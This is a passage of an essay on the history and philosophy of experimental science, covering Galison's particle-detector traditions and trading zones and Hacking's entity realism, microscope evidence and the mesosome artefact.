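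Galison's picture allows breaks in any row, in any order, and sometimes in all rows at once, so it is hard to think of a history that would refute it. His claim that the breaks *usually* fall at different times could be refuted. He supports it with cases rather than a count, and a count would have the same problem as Dyson's, because someone would have to decide what is a break.

### From Scottish weather to particle tracks

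*Image and Logic* is a history of particle detectors. Galison (1999) explains in *What can particle physicists count on?*, a symposium on the book, that it begins with the instruments rather than the theories or the experimental disputes. The earliest of these instruments, the cloud chamber, came out of an interest in weather.

In 1894 the Scottish physicist C. T. R. Wilson saw a glory, a set of coloured rings that sunlight can make on mist, from Ben Nevis. According to the Cloud Appreciation Society's *Cloud-a-Day image for Tuesday 26th May 2026* (2026), he tried to recreate it in the laboratory. He made clouds by letting damp air expand suddenly in a sealed vessel. Air cools as it expands and can then hold less water vapour, so the surplus condenses, normally onto dust. Wilson found that droplets could form even in dust-free air if he expanded it far enough. They were forming on ions, which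 are electrically charged atoms or molecules, and X-rays produced many more ions.

A fast charged particle also leaves ions behind, because it knocks electrons off the molecules it passes. If the air expands at the right moment, each ion collects water and a thin line of cloud marks the particle's path. The Whipple Museum's *Cloud Studies* dates Wilson's chamber to 1895 and his successful photographs to 1911, and says a Cambridge company was making the instrument by 1913. Wilson's early papers contained nineteen pictures, which Bertozzi (2021) calls the first visual catalogue of particle events. Many of the chamber's most important results came only after Wilson's Nobel Prize in 1927.

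Wilson kept studying meteorology after he took up physics. The Royal Society keeps his notebooks in two series, one for each subject, and Galison (1999) points out in *Author's Response* that Wilson was working on both in the years before he published the photographs. A droplet on a single ion was the simplest raindrop, and it also showed where a single charge was. Harrison (2011) describes Wilson's life's work as mainly the study of electricity in the atmosphere, and Cambridge made him Reader in Electrical Meteorology in 1918.

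Wilson's cloud chamber is a good case for the discovery claim. He built the first one two years before J. J. Thomson identified the electron, so he can't have designed it to photograph electrons. But the sixteen years between the chamber and the photographs fit poorly with the idea that discoveries come soon after a new instrument. They fit better with the idea that the date that matters is when someone first uses an instrument in a new way.

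The historian Jeff Hughes, writing in the same symposium, objected that Galison had picked the cloud chamber because we now know it succeeded. In the 1920s it was one of several instruments at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, and nobody could tell which would prove most useful. Hughes also thought the photographs became important because they supported a nuclear research programme that Ernest Rutherford, the head of the laboratory, already had. In 1924 Patrick Blackett used a chamber to show nitrogen nuclei breaking up. Only eight of about 400,000 tracks could count as evidence of this, and Rutherford publicised them heavily while ignoring less favourable results from elsewhere.

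Galison replied that he was asking how physicists came to accept such pictures as evidence, and that many of them did. Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought a track was better evidence for a proton than an eyewitness account is for a shooting, because the picture shows the proton's whole path and nobody sees the bullet. This is a reasonable defence of Galison's claim about belief, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because a history of successful instruments, like a count of discoveries, leaves out the failures.

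### One good picture or many counts

Galison divides particle detectors into two traditions, each with its own teachers, techniques and idea of proof. In the image tradition, physicists used cloud chambers, then nuclear emulsions (thick photographic layers that particles mark directly), then bubble chambers. They hoped for a "golden event," a single picture so clear that it allowed only one explanation. In the logic tradition, physicists used Geiger counters and later spark chambers and wire chambers. These detectors registered that a particle had passed but gave little or no picture of it, so physicists relied on statistics for proof.

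Carl Anderson's discovery of the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, shows how a picture could persuade physicists. A magnetic field bends positive and negative particles in opposite directions, but a negative particle going up leaves the same curve as a positive one going down. Kuhn's generation of critics liked this example because physicists with a new theory could reinterpret an old track. In 1932 Anderson put a lead plate across the middle of his cloud chamber. One track curved more sharply above the plate than below it, so the particle must have been moving upward and lost energy in the plate. Given that direction, the curve meant the particle had a positive charge. It couldn't have been a proton, because a proton would have stopped within about a tenth of the distance.

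Walther Bothe and Werner Kolhörster made a typical logic argument in 1929. They placed one Geiger counter above another and recorded how often both fired at nearly the same moment. Each such coincidence suggested that a single cosmic-ray particle had gone through both counters. When they put four centimetres of gold between the counters, about three-quarters of the coincidences remained. The particles were far more penetrating than most physicists had expected.

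Two counters will sometimes fire together by accident, and the experimenter has to work out how often:

accidental rate = 2 × n₁ × n₂ × τ

Here n₁ and n₂ are the rates at which the counters fire, and τ is the longest gap between two pulses that the circuit still records as simultaneous. Suppose each counter fires five times a second and τ is a thousandth of a second. The circuit will then record 0.05 accidental coincidences a second, or three a minute. If the experimenter records ten coincidences a minute in total, about seven are real, but there is no way to tell which ones. A circuit ten times faster would reduce the accidental coincidences to 0.3 a minute. In this tradition, improving the circuit strengthens the experimenter's argument even if the theory stays the same.

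Physicists who used counters had a fair complaint that a single picture might be a fluke, and those who used pictures could fairly object that a counter records nothing about what happens a few centimetres away. But their standards of proof were closer than Galison's division suggests. Anderson's picture was convincing because he could show how unlikely the other explanations were, and by the time he published in full he had fifteen such tracks from 1,300 photographs.

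Hughes thought the division exaggerated for another reason. In 1932 and 1933 Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini placed Geiger counters above and below a cloud chamber and wired them to trigger it, so that a cosmic ray passing through set off a photograph. This joined the two traditions half a century before they merge in Galison's account, and his book gives it one short paragraph. Galison didn't address the point in his reply. In his favour, the counters served mainly to trigger the photograph, which was still the evidence.

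The full merger came with electronic detectors such as the time projection chamber of the 1980s. A particle crossing this chamber frees electrons from a gas, and an electric field makes them drift to one end. Where they land gives two coordinates, and their drift time gives the third. If they drift at five centimetres per microsecond, electrons that arrive after ten microseconds started 50 centimetres away. A computer then assembles a three-dimensional picture of each event. Because physicists could also count very large numbers of events, they no longer had to choose between detailed pictures and good statistics.

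### The bubble chamber and control of the experiment

Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber in 1952. It contains a liquid kept under pressure and heated above its normal boiling point. When the pressure suddenly drops, the liquid starts to boil along the path of any charged particle, and a camera photographs the bubbles. Particles hit far more nuclei in a liquid than in a gas because a liquid is much denser.

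Glaser hoped that his invention would save small-scale research on cosmic rays, and he tried to trigger it with counters, as Blackett and Occhialini had done with the cloud chamber. This failed because the heat that starts the bubbles disperses too quickly. The pressure has to drop before the particle arrives, whereas in a cloud chamber the ions last long enough for the expansion to come afterwards. Because cosmic rays arrive at random and accelerators deliver their beams on schedule, the bubble chamber suited the large accelerator laboratories that Glaser had wanted to avoid. This is good evidence for the agenda claim, since the physics of the instrument made some research much easier than the research its inventor preferred.

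Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, met Glaser at a conference in April 1953 and then began his own programme, as Stevenson (1993) recalls in *Bubbles 40", The Berkeley Programme*. Glaser's first chamber was an inch long, and Alvarez built one six feet long, according to the American Physical Society (APS). Alvarez filled his with liquid hydrogen and relied on engineers who had learned to handle it for hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. The number of photographs soon reached tens of thousands and eventually, according to Galison (1992) in *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, millions across the world's laboratories.

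No one person could look at that many pictures, so Alvarez modelled his laboratory on the factory-like projects he had joined during the war. Engineers ran the chamber and kept the hydrogen from exploding, programmers wrote software to reconstruct the tracks, and scanners, most of whom were not physicists, went through the film and measured anything interesting. By the 1960s about a hundred people worked on the machine. Alvarez wanted to keep human scanners because he thought they would notice unexpected things that a program would miss. Lew Kowarski, a rival, wanted to automate the reading. They disagreed partly about what physicists should hope to find, because a program recognises only the patterns its programmers specify.

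Physicists in the logic tradition disliked this, even though the results were splendid, according to Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters*. They thought an experimenter should build the apparatus, run it and analyse the results. Galison argues that they wanted control over their own working lives, as a craftsman might, and that they also wanted to be able to change the apparatus during an experiment, because seeing how the results responded gave them confidence in those results. The second motive bears directly on the trust claim, because a physicist who receives a box of film from someone else's chamber has to take more of it on faith.

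The historian Harry Marks read the book as a story of physicists steadily losing touch with their own experiments. Galison disagreed that the loss was steady. Even in Wilson's time, some physicists bought their chambers ready-made. Alvarez's competitors saw his group of about thirty as the end of individual science, but it seems intimate to people in collaborations of 2,500. Computers also gave physicists back some control, since a student in Montana could write her own program and find a new effect in data from a European laboratory.

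That student could analyse the data but could not decide what the accelerator would do next. In large collaborations, as the philosopher Alan Chalmers notes, committees decide which lines of research to pursue. The agenda claim therefore needs some adjustment for big instruments, because the bubble chamber limited what physicists could study, but what they studied within those limits depended heavily on who ran it.

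### Trading zones

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison admits that his 1988 picture made it harder to explain how instrument makers, experimenters and theorists work together, because it gave each group its own standards. He had wanted to describe a solid structure, but the groups looked more like layers separating from one another.

Galison found an answer in anthropology. People from different cultures can trade while disagreeing about what the goods are for, as long as they agree on the exchange. He uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where scientists do something similar. The groups coordinate through a limited shared language while keeping their own beliefs.

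In the early 1900s several theorists disagreed about the mass of the electron. Max Abraham thought the mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field and that the electron was a rigid sphere. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the field but thought the electron flattened as it moved through the ether. Einstein made no assumption about what electrons consist of, and derived his result from how clocks and rulers measure time and space. Kuhn held that such theories use the word "mass" in senses that cannot be fully translated into each other.

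But all these theorists could say how far a fast electron should bend in electric and magnetic fields. Lorentz and Einstein predicted that its resistance to being pushed sideways would grow with its speed v as

m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where m is the mass at rest and c the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light this gives 1.67 times the mass at rest. Abraham's more complicated formula gives about 1.47. Walter Kaufmann sent electrons through such fields, recorded where they struck a photographic plate, and in 1906 reported results that went against Lorentz and Einstein. Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis and was "at the end of my Latin." Einstein suspected a fault in the measurements, but he didn't deny that they mattered, and later experiments supported the formula he shared with Lorentz.

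This is a strong reply to Kuhn, because the theorists accepted the same test even though they knew they disagreed about mass. But Lorentz and Einstein predicted the same curve, so no measurement of this kind could show which of them was right about the ether, and physicists who agreed on the result could still disagree about what it meant.

Galison compares the shared vocabulary of a trading zone to a pidgin, a simplified language that traders use. A pidgin can develop into a creole, which children learn as their mother tongue, and some trading zones grow in a similar way. Biochemistry, for example, began between two fields and is now a subject that students can train in from the start. Other trading zones disappear, as "neutronics" did after 1945. Hughes liked the idea of trading zones but found the comparison with pidgins overstretched. Galison defends the comparison by counting diagrams,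 algebra and computer code as languages, since all of them have rules for combining their parts.

### Technology inside theory

Physicists sometimes took methods as well as results from these exchanges. During the Second World War the theorist Julian Schwinger worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among engineers who simplified their calculations by replacing a complicated component with an imaginary circuit that gave the same output for each input. After the war he faced a similar difficulty in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, where calculations kept producing infinite answers. He used a few measurable quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge, to stand in for the details that no experiment could reach. Schwinger said that his radar work had led him to this approach, which physicists call renormalisation.

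Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan, reached an equivalent theory and also credited his wartime work. His account makes the connection more believable than if it rested on one man's recollection. But Richard Feynman also reached an equivalent theory after spending the war on the atomic bomb, so working on radar was at most one way to arrive at the theory.

Galison's argument about relativity and synchronised clocks, which Dyson disputed, comes from *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003). If one clock sends a signal at noon and the signal takes two millionths of a second to go there and back, the other clock should read noon plus one millionth of a second when the signal arrives. Surveyors used this procedure to find longitudes by telegraph, Poincaré used it in 1898 to explain what "simultaneous" means, and Einstein built his 1905 theory on it. Galison declines to assign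 the procedure to engineering, physics or philosophy alone, and compares it to a crossroads, which lies on every road that meets there. The evidence about Einstein is mostly circumstantial. Swiss patents for synchronising clocks rose sharply in 1904 and 1905, but the rise doesn't show how much they influenced him.

### Whether particle physics is a fair sample

In 1988 Galison explained that he used physics as his example because he knew it best and because it divides unusually clearly into theorists and experimenters, with separate training and careers. That division also makes physics a poor main test of whether instruments, experiments and theories generally have separate histories, since in physics different people work on them. Galison conceded that few microbiologists call themselves experimentalists as opposed to theorists, though he expected to find distinct traditions in their work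 too.

Chalmers suggested that part of the pattern is older and wider than particle physics. Many chemists and physicists worked out over decades that water is H₂O, from evidence on the volumes of gases, electrolysis, vapour densities and organic chemistry, while using the words "atom" and "molecule" in different ways. Chalmers was questioning how new Galison's complex, cooperative science was, but the example also helps Galison, because it makes nineteenth-century chemistry a plausible trading zone.

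Chalmers also asked whether the time arrow under Galison's brick wall points towards progress. Galison answered that each group measures progress differently: accelerator builders by the energy of their beams, theorists by how many forces they can unify, and experimenters by how much data they can process or how small a distance they can probe. The groups can also check one another, as when Kaufmann's measurements tested theories of the electron. That explains why physicists feel that their field is moving forward, but a more powerful beam advances physics as a whole only if someone learns something by using it.

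Galison has since limited the scope of his scheme. He doesn't offer particle physics as typical of scientific method, and in *Trading with the Enemy* he says the division into instruments, experiments and theories doesn't fit Galileo's time or Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. Whether it fits another science is an empirical question that depends on whether that science has fairly stable groups with their own skills and standards. In a field where the same few people build the tools, run the experiments and propose the theories, Galison's account gives much less reason to expect the three to change at different times.

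## Hacking's view that experiment has a life of its own

Galison's staggered bricks explain how experimenters can keep working through a change of theory, but not whether they are right to believe in the things they work with. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking had addressed that question in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), which contains the best-known defence of the trust claim. He argued that physicists should believe in electrons because they use them to do other things. He thought biologists should believe in what they see under a microscope when they can interfere with it and microscopes that work in quite different ways also show it.

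### Electrons as tools

Hacking credited his belief in electrons to a friend who told him about a search for quarks. Theorists thought quarks made up protons and neutrons, and that each had a charge of one third or two thirds of e, the size of the charge on an electron. Everything else physicists had measured had a charge that was a whole multiple of e, so a fractional charge would indicate a loose quark.

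The experimenters cooled a tiny ball of niobium until it became superconducting, which let them float it in a magnetic field. They then gradually changed its electric charge from negative to positive. Hacking explains, in a passage that the blog Oddly Influenced (2025) reprints, that they wanted to know where the charge changed sign. An ordinary ball that starts at −2e and gains one unit at a time goes through −1e, 0 and +1e. A ball with an extra quark of charge +⅓e would go from −1⅔e to −⅔e to +⅓e and never reach zero.

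Hacking asked how they changed the charge. His friend said that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise it or with electrons to lower it. "If you can spray them then they are real," Hacking concluded. The argument behind this remark is called entity realism:

1. Physicists use electrons to change one thing (the charge on a ball) in order to investigate another (quarks).
2. To do this they rely on a few modest facts about what electrons do, which Hacking calls "home truths." Physicists with different theories of the electron can agree on these.
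3. Something that doesn't exist has no effects, so nobody could use it as a tool.
4. So physicists who regularly use electrons as tools should believe that electrons exist, even if every current theory about them turns out to be wrong.

The quarks, unlike the electrons, were open to doubt because they were what the experiment was meant to find. In 1977, William Fairbank's group at Stanford, which ran the niobium experiments, reported charges of a third of e. Other laboratories looked for these charges and found none, but nobody doubted the electrons as a result.

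Hacking's most detailed example is PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists at Stanford built in the 1970s. They shone polarised laser light on a crystal of gallium arsenide, which gave off electrons that mostly spun the same way, and fired these at a target. Electrons with one direction of spin scattered more often than the others, by roughly one part in ten thousand, which showed that the weak nuclear force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Sidzińska's *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* reports that other physicists had discovered the useful property of gallium arsenide by accident. The builders needed to know how electrons respond to light and magnets, but they didn't need a final theory of the electron. Hacking pointed out that PEGGY II would still work even if physicists had to revise their theory of electrons radically.

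A physicist who designs an electron gun already takes electrons for granted, as a carpenter takes hammers for granted. Hacking therefore denied that he was inferring the existence of electrons from the gun's success. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997), a reprint of a 1982 essay, he calls such entities "instruments not for thinking but for doing."

### What experimenters still owe to theorists

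Simons and Vagelli note in *Were experiments ever neglected?* that readers have interpreted Hacking's slogan, "experimentation has a life of its own," in several ways. Most plainly, it means that experimenters often have aims other than testing a theory, such as getting an instrument working or producing an effect more cleanly than anyone has before. Hacking also meant that the effects they learn to produce tend to outlast the theories of the day, as Galison later argued.

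Some observations also came long before anyone could explain them. In the seventeenth century, people noticed that a crystal of Iceland spar shows two images of anything beneath it. In 1845, Michael Faraday found that a magnet can rotate the polarisation of light, but he had no theory of why. Engineers had been building steam engines for over a century when Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits their efficiency.

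But Hacking was careful not to claim that experimental work could exist independently of theory, although he thought that much fundamental research had come before any relevant theory. In the niobium search, theory came first, since nobody would have looked for thirds of a charge if theorists hadn't proposed quarks. He thought the order varies between sciences, and between the early and late stages of the same science. His slogan is therefore weaker than Dyson's claim that most revolutions begin with tools, because Hacking denied that theory always comes first but didn't say how often it does.

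Hacking also claimed that philosophers of science had said almost nothing about experiment, but Simons and Vagelli show that this was wrong. The German philosopher Hugo Dingler published a book on experiment in 1928, in which he too claimed to be a pioneer. From the early 1930s, Gaston Bachelard argued in France that scientists construct new phenomena with their equipment as well as finding them. Hacking was one of several writers who soon gave experiment more attention, and *The New Experimentalism, Topical Hypotheses, and Learning from Error* (Mayo, 1994) lists him and Galison among them.

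Simons and Vagelli also reject the claim that Hacking's generation rediscovered experiment as a subject, partly because later readers drew opposite lessons from Bachelard. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar cited him to support the view that laboratories construct scientific facts, while Hacking thought that an effect created in a laboratory is real. Simons and Vagelli suggest asking what each writer wanted experiment for. A passage quoted in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* shows that Hacking wanted a way out of the argument over whether successful theories are true or merely useful, which he suspected would never end as long as philosophers discussed only theories. Their approach seems right, and it doesn't weaken Hacking's argument, because whether electrons are real doesn't depend on whether Dingler wrote about experiments first.

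### Objections to entity realism

Many critics have replied that nobody can use a thing without having some theory of it. Alan Musgrave imagined someone who believes in hobgoblins but has no beliefs about what they do or what they are like, and said that such a person believes in nothing. Margaret Morrison added that home truths are embedded in larger theories, so physicists can't keep them after abandoning those theories.

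Sidzińska answers with an example from the philosopher Robert Nola. In the 1840s the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that his colleagues were carrying "cadaveric particles" from the dissecting room to women in labour. He made them wash their hands, and far fewer women died. He had no theory of infection, yet he was controlling what we now call bacteria. Musgrave is still partly right, because Semmelweis believed that the particles came from corpses, stuck to hands and washed off. But these beliefs were few and crude, and they have survived every later theory of disease. Electrons are similar, since physicists have kept roughly the same values for the electron's charge and mass while changing their minds completely about what an electron is. (Whether beliefs this modest already count as theory is part of the wider dispute over theory-laden observation, the idea that every observation assumes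 some theory.)

Reiner and Pierson (1995) attack Hacking's reasoning instead. Realists often say that a theory must be roughly true because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Their opponents call this circular, because they dispute whether the best explanation of a success is likely to be true. Hacking thought he had avoided this problem by arguing from how scientists use electrons. Reiner and Pierson argue that he had not, because he still offers the existence of electrons as the best explanation of why the equipment works.

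Sidzińska argues that these critics assume a theory of knowledge that Hacking rejected. She reads him as a follower of the American pragmatist John Dewey, who thought that knowledge is the ability to act successfully, not an accurate mental picture of the world. On this reading, physicists show that they accept electrons by building machines that depend on them, and they don't infer that electrons exist. Sidzińska extends this to everyday life: someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache relies on a real substance without knowing any chemistry, and would be irrational not to accept that it exists.

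This is a good description of how physicists and patients behave, but a sceptic wants to know whether they are right. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and their confidence was no evidence that they were draining off an excess of some harmful fluid. Ibuprofen differs because people who take it do better than similar people who take a placebo. Drawing a conclusion from that comparison is an inference, so Reiner and Pierson seem to have the stronger argument here. The inference is fairly safe, though. If the charge on a ball falls every time someone turns on a beam, the beam is probably carrying negative charge.

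Other critics have looked for people who successfully used things that don't exist. Hasok Chang's example is phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. Georg Ernst Stahl seemed to put it back into a metal's ash by heating the ash with charcoal, which chemists thought was full of phlogiston. This turned the ash back into metal. We would now say that carbon in the charcoal removed oxygen from the ash, so Stahl controlled a real process while wrongly believing that he was adding phlogiston.

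Axel Gelfert gives the example of holes in a semiconductor, which are places where an electron is missing. A hole moves when a neighbouring electron shifts into the gap and leaves a new one, like the empty square in a sliding puzzle. Physicists can inject a current of holes from one material into another, and Gelfert comments that "you can spray them," but "they ain't real."

Sidzińska replies that all these people were manipulating something real, even if they misdescribed it, because something with no physical existence can't turn ash into metal. This saves the argument but greatly weakens it, since she accepts that successful manipulation shows only that one or more real things are involved, not which ones. Stahl could have passed Hacking's test and still been wrong about almost everything he believed about phlogiston. Likewise, a researcher who steers an AI model by changing its internal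 values has learned that those values matter, but may have mislabeled them.

Entity realism also suits some sciences much better than others. Astronomers can't manipulate a distant galaxy. Hacking accepted the consequence and argued in 1989 that astronomers who study gravitational lenses (massive objects that bend the light from things behind them) should aim only for models that fit what they observe. Dudley Shapere thought this absurd, since the lenses have visible effects on light. Sidzińska reads entity realism as holding that manipulation is enough to show that something is real but isn't required. That makes the view consistent, but it then doesn't cover Jupiter's moons in 1610 or nearly everything on Harwit's list of 43 cosmic phenomena. It also doesn't explain why physicists came to believe in quarks through scattering experiments, without ever isolating one.

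### Why biologists believe their microscopes

Hacking's argument about microscopes covers things that people look at as well as things they use. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of the same book, he begins with how little the users of these instruments have known about them. Until 1873 everyone assumed that a microscope works like a magnifying glass. Then Ernst Abbe, a physicist working for the Zeiss company, showed that it depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine detail. If light shines straight through a set of parallel lines a distance d apart, some of it bends away at an angle θ given by

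d sin θ = λ

where λ is the wavelength. The lines show up only if the lens catches at least this first bent beam. For green light of 550 nanometres and a lens that catches beams up to 64 degrees, whose sine is 0.9, the closest lines a user can make out are 550 / 0.9, or about 611 nanometres apart. A drop of oil between the specimen and the lens shortens the wavelength to about 367 nanometres, which brings the limit down to 407.

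Manufacturers used Abbe's theory to make better microscopes, and nobody could have invented some later kinds without a wave theory of light. But before 1873, people had rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes, even though they had the wrong theory of how microscopes worked. Users of the field emission microscope likewise first thought that its pictures of molecules were a kind of shadow, and they went on believing the pictures after learning that they came from diffraction. Hacking concluded that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one.

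Hacking thought that practice gives microscope users confidence in what they see. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn a screw, and watch fluid come out of the tip where she placed it, which makes it hard to believe that the cell wall is an optical artifact.

Another source of confidence is agreement between different kinds of microscope. Under a low-power electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots called dense bodies. Richard Skaer, who taught Hacking in the laboratory, expected to prove that these were artefacts. He put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then looked at specimens with striking arrangements of dots under a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the specimen gives off after staining. The dots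 were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong.

Written out, the argument is:

1. Two instruments show the same detailed arrangement in the same specimen.
2. The instruments depend on unrelated physical processes, so an error in one gives no reason to expect the same error in the other.
3. It would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same arrangement by mistake.
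4. So the arrangement is very probably in the specimen.

To see how unlikely the coincidence would be, suppose a patch of platelet has 100 places where a dot could appear, and each microscope shows five dots. If both sets were random artefacts, they would match about once in 75 million attempts. But this figure depends on the second premise. If the same staining or drying process had created the dots before either microscope was used, we would expect them to match every time.

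Hacking used the metal grid to argue against Bas van Fraassen, who held that science gives us reason to believe only in what people could observe with their unaided senses. Van Fraassen accepted the moons of Jupiter, because somebody could travel there and look, but nobody can shrink to the size of a cell. Hacking replied that we can shrink the object instead. Manufacturers draw the grid and its letters large, in pen and ink, and reduce them photographically until the grid is barely visible. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the letters as drawn. Hacking found it implausible that all of them were wrong, since they rely on unrelated processes.

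A sceptic could object that this relies on the photographic reduction having worked, which nobody can check by eye, though that objection seems rather desperate. A more practical limitation is that the grid is made of metal. A microscope that shows it faithfully may still give a misleading image of a cell, because people have to kill, dry and stain the cell first.

Hacking admits that agreement is "not conclusive reason." Agreement also doesn't show what the structure is. He recalls that *Life* magazine printed an electron microscope picture in 1947 as the first photograph of the gene, although hardly anyone then had a clear idea of what a gene was. Skaer's test also didn't show what the dense bodies do, and Hacking thought biologists needed biochemistry to find out.

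Philosophers call this kind of agreement between independent methods robustness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) gives an example from physics. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin reported thirteen independent ways of working out Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, and they gave similar answers. Many people took this as proof that atoms exist. Sylvia Culp, a philosopher of biology, thinks robustness solves a puzzle that the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust data because they come from a good instrument, but they judge the instrument to be good because it gives the right data. If a second, independent method gives the same data, that supports both the data and the instrument. Culp's example is DNA sequencing, for which biologists developed methods that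 rely on different chemistry and assumptions but read out the same sequence.

### The mesosome

Biologists believed for about twenty years in the mesosome, which looked like a bag of folded membrane inside a bacterium. Microscopists had photographed such structures by 1953, and one of them coined the name in 1960 after finding one in the middle of a cell. Others soon proposed functions for it. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, suggested it was the bacterial equivalent of a mitochondrion, the part of an animal or plant cell that supplies most of its energy. In Antoinette Ryter's model, it attached the cell's DNA to the cell membrane and then split in two, separating the two copies of the DNA before the cell divided.

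Nobody could check this with a light microscope, as Skaer had checked the dense bodies, because bacteria are too small for one to show their internal structure. Electron microscopes need a vacuum, so the standard method was to harden the cells with the fixative osmium tetroxide, embed them in resin and cut them into extremely thin slices.

In about 1967 Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began using a different method called freeze-fracturing, which he describes in his memoir, *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). He froze living bacteria, broke them open in a vacuum, coated the broken surface with metal, and examined the metal copy. He eventually concluded that cells prepared this way had no mesosomes. He then fixed some cells with osmium before freezing them, and the mesosomes appeared.

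When he presented this at conferences he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He ended his 1971 paper by recommending "some care" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from chemically fixed cells, which he admits was milder than what he thought. In 1983 Jacques Dubochet and colleagues confirmed his suspicion in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983). They froze bacteria, sliced them while frozen, and looked at them with no fixative or stain at all. (Dubochet later shared a Nobel Prize for his part in developing this kind of microscopy.) The main results fit together like this:

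| Preparation | Osmium fixative | Mesosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, embedded in resin and sliced | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen alive and broken open | No | No |
| Fixed, then frozen and broken open | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen and sliced, with no fixative or stain | No | No |

The two freeze-fracture rows are the most informative. The species, freezing and microscope were the same in both, so the fixative is the obvious explanation for the difference. Other experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes directly.

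Philosophers have drawn contradictory lessons from this episode. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against robustness. According to Culp's summary in *Defending Robustness* (1994), microscopists spent 15 years treating pictures from various preparation methods as evidence for mesosomes, then decided that the preparations had created them. Rasmussen thought the microscopists had not used robustness to choose between conflicting observations and had often judged an experiment by whether it gave the result they expected, which is the circle Collins described.

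Culp replied that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. In her view, agreement between different methods supported the mesosome at first, but *Defending Robustness* concludes that the more robust body of data eventually counted against it. Microscopists noticed this and were right to change their minds. However, nobody knows how to measure how robust a body of data is, and when some methods show a structure and others don't, people can't simply count methods. Jacob Stegenga argues that evidence from different methods conflicts like this quite often.

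Robert Hudson thinks that microscopists judged mesosomes by asking whether the process that produced a picture was reliable, and that robustness played no part. If they had relied on robustness, he says, they would never have believed in mesosomes at all. They trusted osmium until experiments showed that it damaged membranes. Marcel Weber similarly calls the final demonstration an ordinary test of cause and effect, with the fixative as the cause and the mesosome as the effect.

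Hudson and Weber best explain how the question was settled. In his two freeze-fracture experiments, Nanninga kept one method and changed a single step in it, so the experiments don't rely on agreement between methods. But he had a reason to try this only because two methods had disagreed. Comparing methods was therefore useful mainly as a warning, and interfering with the preparation showed which method was at fault.

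The mesosome is a stronger counterexample to the simple rule that more methods are better than to Hacking's own argument. Methods that share a fixative can share the errors it causes, so their agreement doesn't satisfy his second premise. The evidence from interference was also weak for mesosomes. Biologists can extract mitochondria from a cell more or less intact and measure what they do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody ever isolated a mesosome.

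This defence is easier to make now than it would have been in 1965, when microscopists thought their methods were different enough. To know whether two methods are independent, researchers need to know what each one does to the specimen, and here that meant knowing some of the chemistry of osmium. In *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique*, Gandenberger quotes Culp as saying that scientists depend on theories about how a technique produces its raw data to interpret those data. The trust claim is therefore too strong if it means that researchers need no theory at all. They can do without a theory of what they are looking at, as Skaer did, but they need at least a rough account of how their instruments and preparations could go wrong.

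Mesosomes have since proved modestly useful. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, a study of a toxin made by bacteria living inside an insect, accepts that mesosomes are artefacts of fixation. But its micrographs show many more mesosome-like structures in bacteria exposed to the toxin than in untreated ones, and other researchers have seen the same with antibiotics. Biologists interpret this as a sign that the drug has damaged the membrane. An artefact can provide information about a specimen if there are untreated cells to compare it with.

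### How laboratories make their instruments and theories fit

Hacking later gave a reason to be more suspicious of agreement. In "The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences" (1992), he asked why so much established laboratory science is stable, with results that scientists rarely need to overturn, and offered an explanation other than the obvious one, that the results are true.

Hacking lists fifteen elements of an experiment and sorts them into ideas, things and marks. The ideas include the question, the theory and the experimenters' understanding of their equipment. The things include the specimen, the tools that alter it and the detectors. The marks are the data and everything people do to analyse them. Pierre Duhem had pointed out long before that when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show which assumption behind it was wrong. Hacking, building on work by the sociologist Andrew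 Pickering, added that scientists can change the equipment and the analysis as well as the assumptions. Simons and Vagelli quote his phrase for these adjustable parts, "plastic resources."

Over the years, scientists adjust the parts of a science, such as its theories and instruments, until they fit one another. They then test the theory with instruments they developed alongside it, and they judge whether an instrument is working partly by whether its results fit the theory. Such a science vindicates itself, because it will pass most of its own tests. It might have been just as stable with a different combination of theory and equipment, so its stability is poor evidence that its theories are true.

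Pickering's example was another search for quarks. In Genoa, Giacomo Morpurgo suspended small grains of matter between electrically charged plates and measured the charge on them. At first he found charges of every size, which made no sense whether or not free quarks existed. He moved the plates further apart and then found only whole-number multiples of the electron's charge. He decided that the apparatus was now working properly and reported that he had found no quarks.

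Theory influenced when Morpurgo stopped adjusting his apparatus. If he had expected charges of every size, he might have published the first results. But he would have accepted either whole numbers or thirds, and as far as anyone knows, moving the plates didn't favour either. So the adjustment explains why his results fit one of these two patterns much better than it explains which one they fit. Hacking also didn't think scientists could make just anything fit, because getting the parts to work together is hard and many attempts fail.

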